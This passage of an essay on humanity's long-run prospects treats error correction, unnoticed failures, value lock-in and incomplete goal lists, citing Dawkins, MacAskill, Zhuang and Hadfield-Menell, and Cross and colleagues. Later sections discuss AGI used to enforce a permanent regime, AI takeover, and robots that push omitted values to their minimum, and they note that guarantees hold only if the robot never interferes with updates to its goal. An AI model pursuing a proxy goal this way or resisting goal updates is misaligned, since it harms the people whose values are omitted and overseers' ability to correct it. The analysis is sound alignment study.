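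The result depends on keeping successes. If every attempt restarted all twenty dimensions, ten attempts would raise the chance of clearing them all at once to only about 1 in 100,000. Success would take about a million attempts on average, compared with about six rounds if people retry only the failures.

The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this difference with a computer program described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The phrase has 28 characters, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space, so a single random draw has odds of about 1 in 10⁴⁰ of matching it. Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It then picks the copy closest to the target and repeats the process from there. In one run it reached the full phrase in 43 generations. Dawkins estimated that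 his computer would have needed about 10³⁰ years to find the phrase by drawing whole strings at random.

The retry formula gives a similar result without breeding. If a program redraws only the wrong characters in each round, each redraw has a 1 in 27 chance of being correct. After about 100 rounds, the chance that the whole phrase is correct passes 50%.

But the program can do this only because it already contains the phrase and can count how many characters match. Dawkins pointed out that evolution has no such distant target. He later described other people's programs that evolve spider webs by selecting the webs that catch more flies, with no ideal web to copy. Similarly, people trying to improve a civilisation need to recognise when a change makes things better, but they don't need a picture of the best feasible future.

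A conjunctive standard doesn't help people correct mistakes if they apply it only to the whole, because clearing nineteen of twenty thresholds then counts the same as clearing none. Similarly, if a program searching for a phrase received feedback only on whether the entire phrase was right, it would have no basis for keeping one wrong string over another. People therefore have to judge each dimension separately, and some of the problems on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list are hard to judge even with unlimited time.

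Repeated tries also help less if some dimensions are much harder than others. Suppose each dimension has its own unknown odds, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of failing all T tries on a dimension is then the average of (1 − p)ᵀ, which is 1/(T + 1), so the chance of clearing all n is

P(all) = (T/(T + 1))ⁿ.

With twenty dimensions and ten tries, this chance is 15%, compared with 98% when the odds are known to be 50% on every dimension. A few of the twenty will probably have very low odds, and trying the same approach on them again will mostly fail, so retries work best when people learn from the last attempt.

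### Mistakes that nobody notices

People retry only what they know has failed. Suppose that they ever notice only a share r of their failures, but can retry those as often as they like. A dimension then ends well if it succeeds at once, with probability p, or if it fails and people notice, with probability (1 − p)r. The chance of clearing every threshold can't exceed

(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ.

With twenty dimensions at 50% each, this ceiling is 90% if people notice 99% of failures, 36% if they notice 90%, and 0.3% if they notice half. The ceiling again falls geometrically with the number of dimensions, because each one keeps a risk of (1 − p)(1 − r) that no number of retries can remove. It also assumes that people who have noticed a problem will notice if their repair fails. If they can miss each failed repair as easily as the original failure, noticing 90% of failures gives a ceiling of only 15%.

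There are reasons to think that r is well below 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many past wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, were often far from obvious at the time, even to the people who suffered them. Much of the progress against them came because the victims persuaded, protested and went on strike. Farmed animals, including the about 200 million chickens that people kill each day, can't do this. Companies could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. On moral views that value creating happy lives, people who never come to exist lose out too, and they can't object either.

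A society may therefore notice some kinds of failure easily and almost never notice others. Suppose that fifteen of twenty dimensions concern people who will protest until someone fixes the problem, and that nobody ever notices failures on the other five. If each of those five has a 50% chance of going well, the chance of clearing all twenty is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, even with unlimited retries. Better protection for people who can already speak for themselves would not raise that chance.

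Many people have noticed factory farming and it continues, so noticing a failure isn't enough by itself to correct it. In the formula, a failure counts as noticed only if people with enough power see it as a failure and care enough to act.

Societies can also lose what they have gained. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Suppose that in each round people repair a share p of the dimensions that have failed, but lose a share q of those that were going well. In the long run, each dimension is going well p/(p + q) of the time. If p is 50% and q is 1%, all twenty are going well 67% of the time. If q is 5% instead, this falls to 15%.

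### When corrections stop being possible

For most of history, no mistake was permanent, because rulers died and their successors changed course. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that mistakes could become permanent within the lifetime of people alive today. It uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and far fewer outcomes are realistic afterwards, even if society keeps changing.

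MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. A world government that wanted to make its constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give the AGI authority over robotic soldiers and police. The government could keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. It could also restart the original periodically to check that later versions had not drifted from it, as if the Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant.

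Other technologies would remove the usual sources of change. If rulers could live forever or copy their minds, no successor would replace them. MacAskill imagines a Soviet Union in which every member of the Politburo and the army is a copy of Stalin. Parents or governments might also choose the values of the next generation. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones accept better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, each generation is a new chance to correct moral mistakes, and designing children to share their parents' values would end those chances.

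A bad first division of space could also become permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer.

A ruler would not need all these technologies at once. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible, given how soon AGI could arrive. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the variation in how valuable the future could be, and expects most of that third to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

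The mechanisms are speculative, and no government has yet come close to making its laws permanent. But a fairly small risk of lock-in is enough to take away much of the benefit of retries. Take twenty dimensions with a 50% chance on each try, and suppose that after every round there is some chance that corrections stop for good:

| Chance that corrections stop after each round | Chance of clearing all twenty |
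|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 7% |

A longer list lowers the chance only moderately here. Doubling it to forty dimensions requires about one more round. If the risk is 10%, the society has a 90% chance of reaching that round, so the overall chance falls from 62% to about 56%. The speed of correction matters more. If it takes a generation to notice and repair a failure, few rounds may remain before the technologies MacAskill describes arrive. AI might shorten each round, but it could also make corrections end sooner.

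Lock-in can protect successes as well as failures. A constitution that nobody can repeal might ban slavery forever, reducing the backsliding that lowers the long-run chance of a good future. Ideally, successes would be permanent and failures would stay open to change, but people can arrange this only if they can tell the two apart. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless to anyone who fears that fascists will take over later, but a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democrats.

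### Aiming at the wrong list

Serious effort can also lower the chance of a good future if people work from an incomplete list of what matters. Suppose ten independent dimensions each have a 90% chance of going well by default, so the overall chance is 35%. People then raise nine of them to 99%, but the effort uses up what the tenth needs and cuts its chance to 5%. The overall chance drops to 4.6%. If each dimension had started at 50%, the same effort would have raised the overall chance from 0.1% to 4.6%. Working from an incomplete list is therefore most dangerous when things would otherwise have gone fairly well.

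*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when omitting something from a goal does unlimited damage. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still sacrifice some of it to get more of the attributes in the goal.

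They prove that any incomplete goal, however well chosen, can push value below any level you name, provided two conditions hold:

- For every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The lower the level of value you name, the further it may have to fall.

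The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rose at first, then levelled off and fell below its starting point. This happened for every pair of attributes they tried.

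The loss from omitting an attribute depends on how the attributes combine. If value is the sum of ten attributes under the same kind of limit, leaving one out lowers the best possible total by only about 5%, as long as that attribute falls no lower than zero. If value is their product, leaving one out reduces it to zero. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that every omission is a disaster, because the damage depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall and how much that matters.

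A complete list of what people care about can also fail if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but trades them off differently. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, wrong weights can lead to a result at or below a given level of value if and only if some point on the frontier is at or below that level. The frontier is the set of combinations where one attribute can rise only if another falls. For example, a restaurant that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could, with the wrong weights, serve as many meals as possible to very unhappy customers.

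Suppose the true value of a future is twice its freedom plus its happiness, but people pursue freedom plus twice its happiness. If freedom and happiness compete for 10 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of either, people put everything into happiness. The future is then worth 10 instead of 20. If each becomes harder to increase as it grows, so that their squares can't add up to more than 100, people choose about 4.5 units of freedom and 8.9 of happiness. That future is worth 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, so the same mistake loses a fifth of the value instead of half.

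Cross and colleagues also prove that checking a goal against a large sample of cases can't rule out disaster. In a model where the world varies continuously, a goal can agree with true value almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst possible state, so a powerful enough agent pursuing that goal will end up there. They point out that such a goal isn't particularly natural, and that their theorems show only that bad goals exist, not that training or deliberation is likely to produce them.

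Both papers are about AI systems, but a civilisation that pursues a mistaken ideal with advanced technology would face the same problem, and its mistakes would do more harm as its power grew.

Revising the list as the robot works can prevent much of the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that never wastes resources and a person who regularly updates its goal to name the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement until the attributes outside the goal matter as much at the margin as those in it. If the robot can also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, it can eventually reach the best possible state with a goal that names only two attributes at a time, provided the person keeps updating the goal to pair the attribute that matters most at the margin with the one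 that matters least.

These guarantees require that the robot never interferes with the person's ability to change its goal, and that the person can tell how much each attribute matters. An attribute that nobody has thought of would therefore still be unprotected. MacAskill takes a similar approach to the long-run future. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to any particular vision of the ideal society. He proposes aiming first for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably have very little existential risk, allow many moral outlooks to flourish, and reflect carefully before making major decisions.
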